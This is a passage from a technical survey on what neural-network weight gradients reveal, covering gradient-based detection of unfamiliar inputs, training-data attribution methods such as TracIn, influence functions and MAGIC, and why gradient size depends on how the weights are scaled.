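Lee and AlRegib's target also looks uniform because it treats all classes alike, but their loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question whose right answer is always "yes". The error signal for a class is proportional to its yes-probability minus 1, so the gradient depends on the overall level of the raw class scores, which doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. For example, the raw scores (4.57, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −4.57, −4.57, −4.57) both give the familiar image's softmax probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The yes-probabilities are about (0.99, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for the first set and (0.5, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) for the second. Their distances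 from 1 add up to 1.51 and 3.47, so the second gradient is more than twice as large as the first for the same prediction. The two groups measured different quantities, so their findings don't contradict each other.

### A test against scores that need no gradient

If GradNorm is a product of two numbers from the forward pass, gradients may add nothing to its success. Igoe, Chung and colleagues investigated this in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022), using public, pretrained classifiers for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Each classifier had to distinguish its own kind of image from the other two, giving six pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

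They also devised a gradient score of their own, ExGrad. It takes each class in turn as the target, measures the size of the gradient, and averages these sizes using the network's predicted probabilities as weights. For the last layer, the result is

ExGrad = 2 × (sum of |h_i|) × (sum of p_k (1 − p_k))

In the four-class example, this value is 0.71 for the familiar image and 5.76 for the unfamiliar one, so a high value here indicates an unfamiliar input. The table gives average AUROCs over the six pairs. The last column uses only the factor that depends on the predicted probabilities.

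| Score | Gradient, all layers | Gradient, last layer | Output factor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.935 |
| ExGrad | 0.926 | 0.925 | 0.933 |

Neither score gained much from the gradients of the earlier layers, and both did slightly worse than their own output factors. GradNorm's output factor beat its full last-layer score on five of the six pairs. The exception was CIFAR-10 against house numbers, where the full score reached 0.995 and the output factor 0.948.

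These differences are small compared with the variation between pairs, whose standard deviation was between 0.05 and 0.09 for the scores in the table. The six pairs also aren't independent tests, because they come from only three datasets. Another gradient score in the study shows how easy it is to do better than chance on these datasets. It averages the gradients themselves over the network's predicted probabilities and measures the length of the average. That average is zero for every input, just as the average Fisher score is zero over data drawn from a model. Yet the score reached 0.741 with the last layer, presumably because of rounding errors that depend on the size of the numbers.

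On the ImageNet test, using the output alone was no longer better. GradNorm reached 0.864, compared with 0.816 for its output factor alone, so the size of the activations helped. ExGrad fell to 0.694. Igoe and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested that the large number of classes might be the cause. ExGrad's two factors also work against each other, since familiar images tend to have larger activations, which raise the score, but more confident predictions, which lower it.

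Gradients were still unnecessary. Igoe and colleagues multiplied the total size of the activations by the energy score and got 0.879, with a higher AUROC than GradNorm on all four collections. A different measure of the activations raised this to 0.917, but they chose it using the test images, so the figure is too optimistic. They conclude that GradNorm works because it combines activations with the output, not because it uses gradients. For the last layer, the formula already proves that the gradient's size contains no information beyond h and p. The experiments show that other combinations of activations and output can work better.

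### Do large gradients mean missing features?

Igoe and colleagues also reject Lee and AlRegib's explanation that an unfamiliar input has a large gradient because the network would have to learn new features for it. They point out that the gradient comes from one image and an artificial label. The network could fit that label without learning any useful feature, because it only has to change its output for that image, and its outputs for other images don't have to stay correct.

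BatchGrad is a score designed to test the explanation more fairly. It adds one correctly labeled training image per class to the loss for the new image, so that a good fit requires a real classifier. If large gradients reflected missing features, gradients from all layers, including those that compute features, should do better than gradients from the last layer alone. But the average AUROC was 0.787 for all layers and 0.925 for the last layer.

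The individual results are less decisive than these averages.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | All layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MNIST | 0.843 | 0.851 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.947 | 0.922 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.950 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.505 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.502 | 0.921 |

For the SVHN and MNIST classifiers, the two versions are equally good on average. The whole difference comes from the CIFAR-10 classifier, where the all-layer version does no better than guessing. The score itself may be at fault, because the training images add the same fixed list of numbers to every new image's gradient. If those numbers are large, they outweigh the part that depends on the new image. Adding gradients also doesn't measure how hard it would be to fit all the images together, since measuring that would require training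 the classifier on them.

The experiment therefore does not support the missing-features explanation, but it is only weak evidence against it, and Igoe and colleagues ran it only on the small datasets. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues scored 0.851 using the gradients of the highest block below the last layer, almost as good as the 0.863 they got from the last layer. That block does compute features, but its gradients are also products of activations and error signals, so they could be large for familiar images for the same reasons as the last layer's. Comparing them with the size of the block's own activations would help settle the question, but neither study reports that comparison.

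### Direction instead of size

GradNorm does not use a gradient's direction, which might still separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. GradCon used direction in autoencoders, but had to train them to produce gradients with similar directions. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similarity that arises in ordinary classifiers. After training, two images of the same class usually have similar output gradients, while images of different classes have nearly unrelated ones. The gradients of familiar images therefore lie close to a subspace with roughly one dimension per class, while the full space has one dimension per weight.

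To find this subspace, GradPCA computes the average output gradient of each class and subtracts the overall average. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these class averages vary most. To score a new image, GradPCA subtracts the same overall average from the image's gradient and takes the cosine of the angle between the result and the subspace.

For example, suppose a network has three weights and two classes, with average gradients (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The overall average is (1, 1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), so the subspace is the first axis. A new image with the gradient (3, 1, 0.2) becomes (2, 0, 0.2), and its cosine with that axis is 0.995. An image with the gradient (3, 1, 2) becomes (2, 0, 2), and its cosine is 0.71, so it counts as less familiar. The method uses output gradients, so it doesn't require a label, but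 it does have to reduce the class scores to a single number before differentiating.

Seleznova and colleagues also prove that an input is certainly unfamiliar if it falls outside the subspace that contains all familiar inputs. In practice, they can only estimate that subspace, so they add a margin for error. The proof applies to any continuous description of the input, including activations, so it is not a reason to prefer gradients. They prefer gradients because the low-dimensional pattern appears more reliably in them and because the space around it is much larger, which makes an unfamiliar input less likely to land in the subspace by accident.

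The table gives average AUROCs for a network that was pretrained on a large general collection, adapted to CIFAR-100, and tested on six collections of unfamiliar images.

| Method | Works on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel PCA | Activations | 0.954 |
| GradPCA | Gradients | 0.940 |
| GradOrth | Gradients | 0.929 |
| Revisited PCA | Activations | 0.926 |
| Nearest neighbours | Activations | 0.922 |
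| Mahalanobis | Activations | 0.907 |
| Projected Gradients | Gradients | 0.879 |

GradPCA did better than most of the activation methods but worse than kernel PCA, a version of principal component analysis that can follow curved patterns. This ranking doesn't suggest that gradients are better than activations in general. A stricter test would apply GradPCA's procedure to the activations that enter the same layer. Revisited PCA is the closest to this test, and GradPCA scored only 0.014 higher.

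Seleznova and colleagues claim that GradPCA performs consistently, not that it is always the best method. It had the highest average over their six combinations of dataset and network, and was among the top three methods in nearly all of them. Consistency is valuable because they found that a detector's performance can change a lot between two networks with the same architecture and training data. Methods based on regular patterns, such as GradPCA, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis, worked best on pretrained networks, while methods that detect signs of abnormal behaviour, such as an unconfident prediction, were more competitive on networks trained from scratch.

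*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) also starts from the direction of gradients, but takes them with respect to activations instead of weights. Gu and colleagues observed that these gradients point in similar directions around a familiar image and in scattered directions around an unfamiliar one. Their method sets the 5% of activations that most affect the predicted class to zero, estimates the new class scores, and computes the energy score from them. Removing these activations should lower the classifier's confidence more for unfamiliar images, because that confidence often depends on a few accidental activations. On CIFAR-10, the method scored 0.980, compared with 0.972 for ConjNorm, the best competing method tested. This is a good result for a detector that uses gradients to alter activations, but it isn't evidence about weight gradients.

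### Models that give a probability to the image itself

A generative model assigns a probability to the image rather than to a label, so its weight gradient can be computed without making up a label. The probability is an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. Models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs tend to assign higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, instead use the size of the Fisher score, which is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights. Like Lee and AlRegib, they expect it to be larger for unfamiliar images, because training has made the gradients of familiar ones small.

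The gradient has a theoretical advantage over the probability. For continuous data such as images, the model's output is a probability density, and its value depends on how we represent the image. Describing colours by hue and saturation instead of red, green and blue adds a term to the log-density of each image. That term doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it disappears when we take the gradient with respect to them.

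The natural measure of a Fisher score's size is the Fisher kernel of an image with itself, which requires the Fisher information matrix. Dauncey and colleagues use Glow, a 44-million-parameter network for which that matrix would occupy about 7,700 terabytes. They replace the matrix with a single number per layer, which amounts to measuring each layer's gradient separately. Gradient sizes differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so a few layers would dominate a total. On held-out familiar images, they record the average and spread of the logarithm of each layer's squared gradient length. A new image gets a high warning score if its values are improbable given those averages and spreads.

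This rule flags images whose gradients are unusually small or unusually large, so it could work even if unfamiliar images didn't have larger gradients. The paper's plots do generally show larger gradients for unfamiliar images.

Dauncey and colleagues trained a Glow model on each of five image collections and tested each model on the other four. For single images, their gradient-based score beat the typicality test, which flags images whose probability is unusually high or low, in 17 of the 20 combinations. With a model trained on traffic signs, for example, the gradient score distinguished the signs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.347 for the typicality test. Both methods failed when the model had trained on small ImageNet pictures and the unfamiliar images were faces, with AUROCs of 0.300 and 0.286. Scoring five images at once raised the gradient method's AUROC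 on that pair to 0.851, but this only helps if the whole group is unfamiliar. On diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, neither method was consistently better.

The gradients of a generative model thus contain information about unfamiliarity that its probabilities lack. But Dauncey and colleagues did not compare the gradients with the activations of the same layers, and GradNorm lost its apparent advantage in that comparison.

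## Does a gradient predict how training on the input would change the network?

Gradients are often unnecessary for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because activations and outputs work about as well. Predicting the effect of training is a more natural use for gradients. The gradients of two inputs should predict how a training step on one would change the network's response to the other. Researchers can check this prediction by taking the step, or by retraining the network without some of its data.

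### Moving the output for one input and watching another

Charpiat and colleagues based their similarity measure on how much adjusting the weights to change the output for input A also changes the output for input B. The network can treat the two inputs separately if B's output hardly changes, but training can't easily teach it to tell them apart if B's output changes as much as A's.

For a network with a single output, let g_A and g_B be the output gradients of the two inputs. The smallest weight change that moves the output for A by a small amount ε is

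change in the weights = ε × g_A / ‖g_A‖²

To first order, the output for B moves by the dot product of g_B with this change:

movement of B = ε × (g_A · g_B) / ‖g_A‖²

In the two-weight model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the output gradient is simply the input. For A = (1, 0) and B = (2, 2), the dot product is 2 and the squared length of g_A is 1, so raising the output for A by 1 raises the output for B by 2. The squared length of g_B is 8, so raising the output for B by 1 raises the output for A by only 0.25. Charpiat and colleagues remove this asymmetry by dividing the dot product by both lengths:

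similarity = (g_A · g_B) / (‖g_A‖ × ‖g_B‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, here 2 / 2.83 = 0.71. In this linear model the result depends only on the inputs, but in a deep network the gradients also depend on the weights, so two inputs can be similar in one network and dissimilar in another. A network with ten outputs has a dot product for every pair of outputs, giving a ten-by-ten table. Charpiat and colleagues normalise the table in a similar way and average its diagonal.

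Theorists call the unnormalised dot product the neural tangent kernel. Suppose a program takes one small training step of size s on all n training examples at once. The output for B then moves by

−s × [k(B, 1) e₁ + … + k(B, n) e_n]

where k(B, i) is the dot product of the output gradients of B and example i, and e_i is the error signal at the output for example i. The kernel determines how far each example's error affects B. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, with suitably scaled weights, the kernel stays fixed throughout training, so its initial value predicts the whole course of training. In ordinary networks it changes as the network learns, and a kernel computed from the trained weights is accurate only for small further changes. Mu and colleagues' linear approximation of fine-tuning has the same limitation.

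Charpiat and colleagues checked the measure on networks that learned a sine wave. The number of inputs similar to a given one fell in inverse proportion to the wave's frequency, as it should if a higher frequency requires the network to distinguish inputs that lie closer together. On aerial photographs, the nearest neighbours of a suburban scene usually had the same kinds of buildings and vegetation. For one residential area, gradients chose sensible neighbours where the activations of a standard image classifier did not. But that classifier had learned a different task, so the comparison does not separate the effect of using gradients from the effect of using a network trained on the relevant task.

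### How a network learned from misaligned maps

Charpiat and colleagues developed the measure while trying to explain a surprising result. They had trained networks to align satellite images with maps of building outlines, even though the training maps were themselves badly aligned. They trained a network, used it to realign the training maps, and repeated this for three rounds. On an area that people had aligned by hand, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. To check whether a few perfectly aligned maps were responsible, they added more errors to the training maps and started again, and the results were about as good.

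Averaging can explain how this is possible. Suppose an image appears four times in the training data, with labels that are off by +4, −3, +1 and −2 pixels. The network has to give the same answer each time, and the answer with the smallest total squared error is the average of the labels, where these errors cancel. If n labels have independent errors, the typical error of their average is smaller than that of a single label by a factor of √n.

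Real images don't repeat exactly, so Charpiat and colleagues used similar images instead. At the end of training with a squared error, the total gradient is zero:

sum over j of (prediction_j − label_j) × g_j = 0

Taking the dot product with the output gradient of one image, i, gives

sum over j of (prediction_j − label_j) × (g_j · g_i) = 0

If we weight each image by its dot product with image i, the average prediction around i therefore equals the average label. Errors in the labels cancel over all the images that the network treats as similar.

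Charpiat and colleagues estimated that this averaging reduced random label errors to 2% of their original size, the same reduction that 2,500 exact copies of each image would give. An 18-pixel error would shrink to less than half a pixel, so most of the remaining error must have another source. They found that predictions differed from the average prediction for similar images by 4.4 pixels on average, which is close to the final median error.

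The explanation assumes that the label errors are independent and average to zero. If every map were shifted in the same direction, the network would learn the shift. The explanation also assumes that training reached a point where the total gradient is zero, which Charpiat and colleagues suspect did not happen in the second round. A stricter test would be to train without the similar images and check whether the errors return.

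### From outputs to losses

Training reduces a loss, so predicting its effects usually calls for weight gradients. If g_A and g_B now stand for the weight gradients of the two inputs, a training step of size s on A changes the loss on B as follows:

fall in B's loss ≈ s × (g_A · g_B)

In the one-weight model with w = 2, the input 3 with target 7 has gradient −3. The input 1 with target 5 also has gradient −3, since its output is 2 and its error is −3. For a step of 0.01 on the first example, the formula predicts that the loss on the second will fall by 0.09, and it actually falls by 0.0896. If the second example has target 0 instead, its gradient is +2 and the formula predicts a rise of 0.06, while the actual rise is 0.0605.

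The second input is 1 in both cases, so its output gradient and its output-gradient similarity to the first example are the same. Only the target differs, which reverses the sign of the effect on the loss. Output gradients show whether training on A would move the output for B, while weight gradients show whether that movement would reduce the loss on B.

### TracIn and influence functions

A single step is rarely what people want to know about. They usually ask how a training example contributed to the finished network. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up the one-step predictions over several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training:

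TracIn(A, B) = sum over checkpoints of s × (g_A · g_B)

The gradients are computed using the weights at each checkpoint. The sum estimates how much the training steps on A lowered the loss on B when they took place. It does not predict how the network would have turned out without training on A, because later steps would have started from different weights.

Later steps can undo most of an earlier one. In the one-weight model, a step of size 0.1 on the input 3 with target 7 changes the weight from w to 0.1 × w + 2.1. If an earlier example had shifted w by 0.5, only 0.05 would remain after this step. TracIn leaves out this effect. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, describe a more complete formula that multiplies the gradient of A by a factor like this 0.1 for every later step.

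Influence functions estimate how a training example affects the fully trained model. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to machine-learning models in 2017. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) explains them by giving every training example an importance, normally 1, that multiplies its loss during training. The trained network's loss on B then depends on all the importances, and the influence of A is the derivative of that loss with respect to A's importance. Removing A lowers its importance from 1 to 0, so the derivative gives a first-order prediction of how the removal would change the loss on B.

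If training always reaches the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, the prediction has a simple form:

rise in B's loss without A ≈ g_B · H⁻¹ g_A

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss with respect to the weights. It measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights move in each direction. A change that would steeply raise the loss on the training data as a whole counts for little, even if A's gradient is large in that direction.

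For example, suppose a one-weight model has three training examples, all with the input 1 and with the targets 1, 3 and 5. The best weight is their average, 3. The example with target 5 has the gradient 3 − 5 = −2, and H is 3 because each example contributes 1. The formula predicts that removing this example will change the weight by −2/3, to 2.33. The correct new weight is 2, the average of 1 and 3. The predicted change is too small because H still includes the curvature of the removed example, which would hardly matter with a thousand examples.

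When a probability model fits a large dataset well, H is approximately the Fisher information matrix multiplied by the number of examples. The influence formula is then approximately Jaakkola and Haussler's Fisher kernel divided by the number of examples.

Deep networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, and their Hessians are too large to store. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models in 2023 with an approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces each layer's part of H with a product of two smaller matrices, one built from activations and one from error signals. Programs also usually add a small constant λ to the diagonal, so that they never divide by a curvature near zero. This addition changes what the formula estimates. The vector (H + λI)⁻¹ g_A is the weight change δ that minimises

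−g_A · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + ½ λ‖δ‖²

The first term rewards a higher loss on A, the second penalises damage to the rest of the training, and the third penalises moving far from the current weights. The formula therefore describes a slightly adjusted version of the existing network that no longer fits A, which may be quite different from a network trained without A. Ilyas and Engstrom cite 2022 work by Bae, Ng and colleagues for the general point that approximate influence functions can have an entirely different interpretation in deep learning.

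### Dot products favour large gradients

The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If B has the gradient (1, 0), a training example with the gradient (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with it, and one with the gradient (10, 10) has a dot product of 10. The cosines are 1 and 0.71, so ranking the two examples by cosine reverses their order.

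The dot product ranks the examples correctly by the effect of a training step, because a step on the second example moves the weights further at the same learning rate. But it is a poor guide for a program that explains a decision by showing the user a similar training example, because a few examples with very large gradients, such as mislabelled ones, could rank near the top for many different inputs.

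In 2020, Hanawa and colleagues compared several similarity measures as a source of such explanations. In one test, the training example rated most similar to an input had to belong to the same subclass. *Neural Random Projection* (Savushkin, Benkovich and Golubev, 2020) reports that the cosine of gradients did best. It uses spam to illustrate why subclasses are useful. A network that has learned only to separate spam from other messages might also help group spam by campaign, without campaign labels.

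Savushkin and colleagues see two practical drawbacks in gradients. Each input needs a backward pass, and its gradient has one entry per weight for every output. They instead use only the activations of the last hidden layer. In an ordinary network, that layer has usually lost information about subclasses because the task did not require it. They therefore changed the training to keep the units in each layer from duplicating one another, and report competitive results on handwritten digits and medical examinations. This suggests that gradients did well partly because they include information from every layer. Ordinary gradients still require no special training.

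### Why the predictions go wrong

In the one-weight model, the first-order prediction becomes less accurate as the step grows. For the input 3 and target 7, the loss is 0.5 and the squared gradient is 9. At a step of 0.1, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.9, which is more than the whole loss. It actually falls by 0.495, to 0.005. At a step of 0.3, the formula predicts a fall of 2.7, but the weight overshoots to 2.9 and the loss rises by 0.945.

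The difference is the curvature term, which is 0.405 for the step of 0.1. Training takes thousands of steps, each with an error of this kind, and the earlier errors affect the later steps.

Adam, the optimiser mentioned with GradCon, causes a different problem. It divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size in recent steps. Suppose A has the gradient (10, 1) and B has the gradient (1, −5). Their dot product is 5, so a plain step on A should lower B's loss. If the typical sizes are 10 and 1, Adam uses (1, 1) in place of A's gradient. The dot product of (1, 1) with B's gradient is −4, so a step on A should now raise B's loss. Adam also carries part of each gradient into later steps, which this calculation leaves out.

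Deng and colleagues measured how much this matters. They left one example out of a single training step, repeated all the other steps exactly, and recorded the change in the final loss on a test input. They then compared these changes with predictions from the standard formula for plain gradient descent and with predictions that followed the calculations of AdamW, the version of Adam used to train the networks. The table gives some of the rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted order was right and 0 means it was no better than chance.

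| Network and data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Accounting for the optimiser improved every result, often by a factor of about two. A high learning rate, which makes the steps larger, made both formulas less accurate. Predictions also got worse the more training steps followed the omitted example. For the small image network at the highest learning rate, even the corrected formula was almost useless.

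### Checking the predictions by retraining

Most users of these methods want to know what would happen if a set of examples had never been in the training data. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score. A researcher removes a random subset of the training data, retrains the network, and records its loss on a test input. The predicted effect is the sum of the method's scores for the removed examples. The researcher repeats this with many subsets, computes the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses for each test input, and averages the correlations over test inputs. Adding the scores assumes that examples don't interact, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes for both classical and Bayesian influence functions.

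By this standard, influence functions have done poorly on deep networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi called them fragile in the title of a 2021 paper. Ilyas and Engstrom cite that paper as part of the evidence that influence estimates correlate only moderately with the results of retraining.

Ilyas and Engstrom asked whether poor predictions came from the first-order approximation itself or from the shortcuts people take to compute it. Their method, MAGIC, computes the exact derivative with respect to each training example's importance by backpropagating through the entire training run. They also fixed the random seed so that only the data differed between runs. When they removed 1% of the data, MAGIC's predictions for an image classifier had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model, MAGIC reached 0.97, while existing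 methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's accuracy declined as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, as expected of a first-order approximation.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, found much the same with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2.

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of training | 0.387 |
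| EK-FAC | The final network and an approximate H | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final network, compressed gradients and an empirical Fisher matrix | 0.184 |

So a first-order prediction can be very accurate if the derivative accounts for all of training. That derivative can't be computed from the finished network's weight gradients alone. MAGIC also has to be run again for every test input, and each run takes three to five times as much computation as training. It works only if small changes in the data have smooth effects, and Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes had to change the training procedure or start from a partly trained network to make the effects smooth.

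Random variation between training runs also lowers the scores. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, express the effect as

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of retrainings per subset and λ, unrelated to the constant above, is the variance due to random training differences divided by the variance due to the data. They estimate λ at 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, when each subset contains half of the data. Even a perfect predictor of the average outcome would then score only 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, λ is 0.39, and the limit with five retrainings is 0.96.

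On GPT-2, Vary and colleagues got 0.464 for EK-FAC, and Quirke and colleagues got 0.257. The two figures aren't comparable, because Vary and colleagues averaged the scores of ten models and retrained each subset with five seeds. Noise cannot explain EK-FAC's low score in the Bergson comparison, because MAGIC scored 0.983 against the same retrained models.

Removing random subsets tests many examples at once. Testing examples one at a time takes more runs because each effect is tiny. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a test for only 50 training examples of GPT-2 small. For each of 50 random seeds, it requires one run on all the data and 50 runs that each leave out one example, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

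Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested plain gradient similarity most directly, in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and studied 100-step stretches of training before, during and after the model learned to solve a new kind of problem. For each stretch, they removed 512-token blocks of training data, retrained from the same starting point, and measured the loss on held-out problems. With a 152-million-parameter model, MAGIC's median score was at least 0.86 in all four stretches and at least 0.99 in three. The dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the same retraining runs.

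This result is a serious problem for gradient signatures because the dot product failed even over 100 steps. It doesn't contradict the one-step formula, which is accurate for a small enough step of plain gradient descent. But it means that, without checking, nobody should treat a high dot product as evidence that one text helped a network learn another.

MAGIC also failed over long enough stretches of training. Over a full run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-parameter model, the derivative it tracked grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. Nearly 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth gave finite scores, but their correlations with the results of retraining were 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, each with 12 removed subsets. Neither correlation was distinguishable from chance.

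The scores were also specific to one training run. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained on the same blocks with a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the new rankings of individual blocks correlated with the original ones at between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns across kinds of data were more stable, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the team removed all worked examples for eight passes through the data, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after removing data at random. Part of this effect may come from format, because the worked examples looked like the test problems.

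### Perturbing the weights instead of differentiating

A gradient describes only infinitesimal weight changes. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses finite ones. Starting from a trained network, a program samples nearby settings of the weights that keep the overall training loss low, and records the loss on every input at each setting. The loss kernel of two inputs is the covariance of their losses across these settings. It is positive if the same weight changes tend to raise the loss on both inputs.

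For small perturbations, this comes back to gradients. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the weight changes, the covariance of the losses is approximately

g_A · Σ g_B

If the noise on every weight is independent and has equal variance, this is a constant times the dot product of the weight gradients. If the weights vary more in directions where the training loss is flat, so that Σ is proportional to H⁻¹, it is a constant times the influence formula. Adam and colleagues present their kernel as a generalisation of Bayesian influence functions from training examples to any pair of inputs.

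Larger perturbations can also show that two inputs are related when the network already fits both and their gradients are zero. In the model y = 2x, the input 3 with target 6 and the input 1 with target 2 both have zero loss and zero gradient, so the dot product of their gradients is zero. Raising the weight by 0.1 increases the losses to 0.045 and 0.005, and raising it by 0.2 increases them to 0.18 and 0.02. The loss kernel detects that the losses rise together, which happens because both outputs depend on the same weight.

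Adam and colleagues first tried the kernel on a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had learned addition and division modulo 97 perfectly. If the network uses separate weights for the two tasks, the covariance between the tasks should in theory be zero. The measured covariances between tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger, and a map of 10,000 inputs split into an addition cluster and a division cluster. A small third cluster contained divisions of zero, whose answer is always zero. However, the two tasks used different input symbols, so some weights were separate by design. Adam and colleagues also did not know how the network performed either task, so they could not confirm that it used separate mechanisms.

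They then computed the kernel for Inception-v1, an image classifier, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Neighbouring photographs often shared a texture, shape, colour or layout. The map resembled WordNet, the dictionary-based hierarchy behind the ImageNet classes. Animals were on one side and objects on the other, with groups such as dogs, birds and insects within the animals. The untrained network's kernel had no such structure. During training, the broad division appeared first and the finer groups later, so the structure reflects what the network learned and not only the pixels.

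Computing the ImageNet kernel took three hours on four A100 processors, and the results depend on how far the program lets the weights move. Adam and colleagues describe the results as correlational rather than causal, and use them to suggest hypotheses for more targeted experiments. They also leave open how the kernel relates to similarity between activations.

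## Does gradient size show where in the network an input is handled?

Backpropagation gives every layer its own gradient, so a researcher can plot gradient size layer by layer. The layer with the largest gradient is not necessarily the one that handles the input. Kwon and colleagues considered a similar connection in GradCon's decoder layers, but their results gave it little support. The idea that gradients show where a network handles information is also common in machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained network. *SIMU* (2025) lists several unlearning methods that use gradients to pick out important weights or neurons and then change only those.

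A layer might "handle" an input in the sense that changing the layer would reduce the loss most, that the layer stores the relevant information, or that it carries out the computation behind the output. These can come apart even in a network with two weights:

y = v × ReLU(u × x)

Suppose both weights start at 1, so the input 3 gives the output 3. A program then trains the network to output 6 for this input while holding u fixed, which raises v to 2. Everything the network has learned is now in v. If we ask for 7 instead, the error signal at the output is −1 and the gradients are

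for u: −1 × 2 × 3 = −6

for v: −1 × 3 = −3

The larger gradient belongs to u, which did not change during training. The computation depends on both weights, because setting either to zero makes the output zero.

### The same function with different gradients

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by 10 multiplies its output by 10. We can therefore multiply u by 10 and divide v by 10 without changing what the network computes.

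| Network | u | v | Output for x = 3 | Gradient for u | Gradient for v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 6 | −6 | −3 |
| Rescaled | 10 | 0.2 | 6 | −0.6 | −30 |

The gradient for u was twice the gradient for v and is now a fiftieth of it, so their ratio has changed by a factor of 100. This change can't come from a difference in how the two networks handle inputs, because they give the same output for every input. In this small network, the ratio is v/u for any input that activates the ReLU, so it contains no information about the input.

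The same thing happens with whole layers if we multiply the weights and biases of one layer by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10. Each hidden unit can even have its own factor, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) points out, so a network with a thousand hidden units has a thousand scales we can set freely. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this freedom to criticise measures of how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) calls this freedom superfluous and argues that it should ideally not affect tools for analysing networks.

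Raw gradients do predict how training would proceed from a particular set of weights. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that rescaling a unit changes how fast its incoming weights learn relative to its outgoing ones. In the example, a training step of size 0.001 raises the output from 6 to 6.05 in the original network and from 6 to 6.90 in the rescaled one.

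Comparing two inputs within one layer is safer than comparing two layers. Rescaling the whole layer by a single factor multiplies both inputs' gradients by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change.

### Quantities that survive rescaling

Rescaling doesn't change the product of a weight and its gradient. For u, the product is 1 × −6 before rescaling and 10 × −0.6 afterwards, both equal to −6. It measures how fast the loss changes as the weight grows in proportion to its size, so raising u by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.06. The product poorly predicts the effect of removing the weight. The first-order estimate of the increase in loss from setting u to zero is 6, but the loss rises by 24, from 0.5 to 24.5.

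The product for v is also −6, because the incoming and outgoing products balance at every ReLU unit. The products for the incoming weights and the bias add up to the unit's sum times the error signal at that sum. The products for the outgoing weights add up to the unit's output times the error signal at that output. These two totals are equal when the ReLU is active, and both are zero when it isn't. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) gives this balance as a consequence of the freedom to rescale.

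It follows that in a ReLU network without biases, every layer has the same total score. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) explains how this affects programs that delete weights with low scores of this kind. A layer's average score is inversely proportional to its number of weights, so a layer with 1,000 weights has ten times the average of a layer with 10,000. The smallest layer therefore has the highest average, whether or not it is the most important.

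Totals of absolute values can differ between layers. If one layer has the products 5 and −4 and another has 1 and 0, both add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 9 and 1. This comparison is also unaffected by rescaling. It measures how sensitive the loss is to proportional changes in single weights, so it still describes the effect of changing the network.

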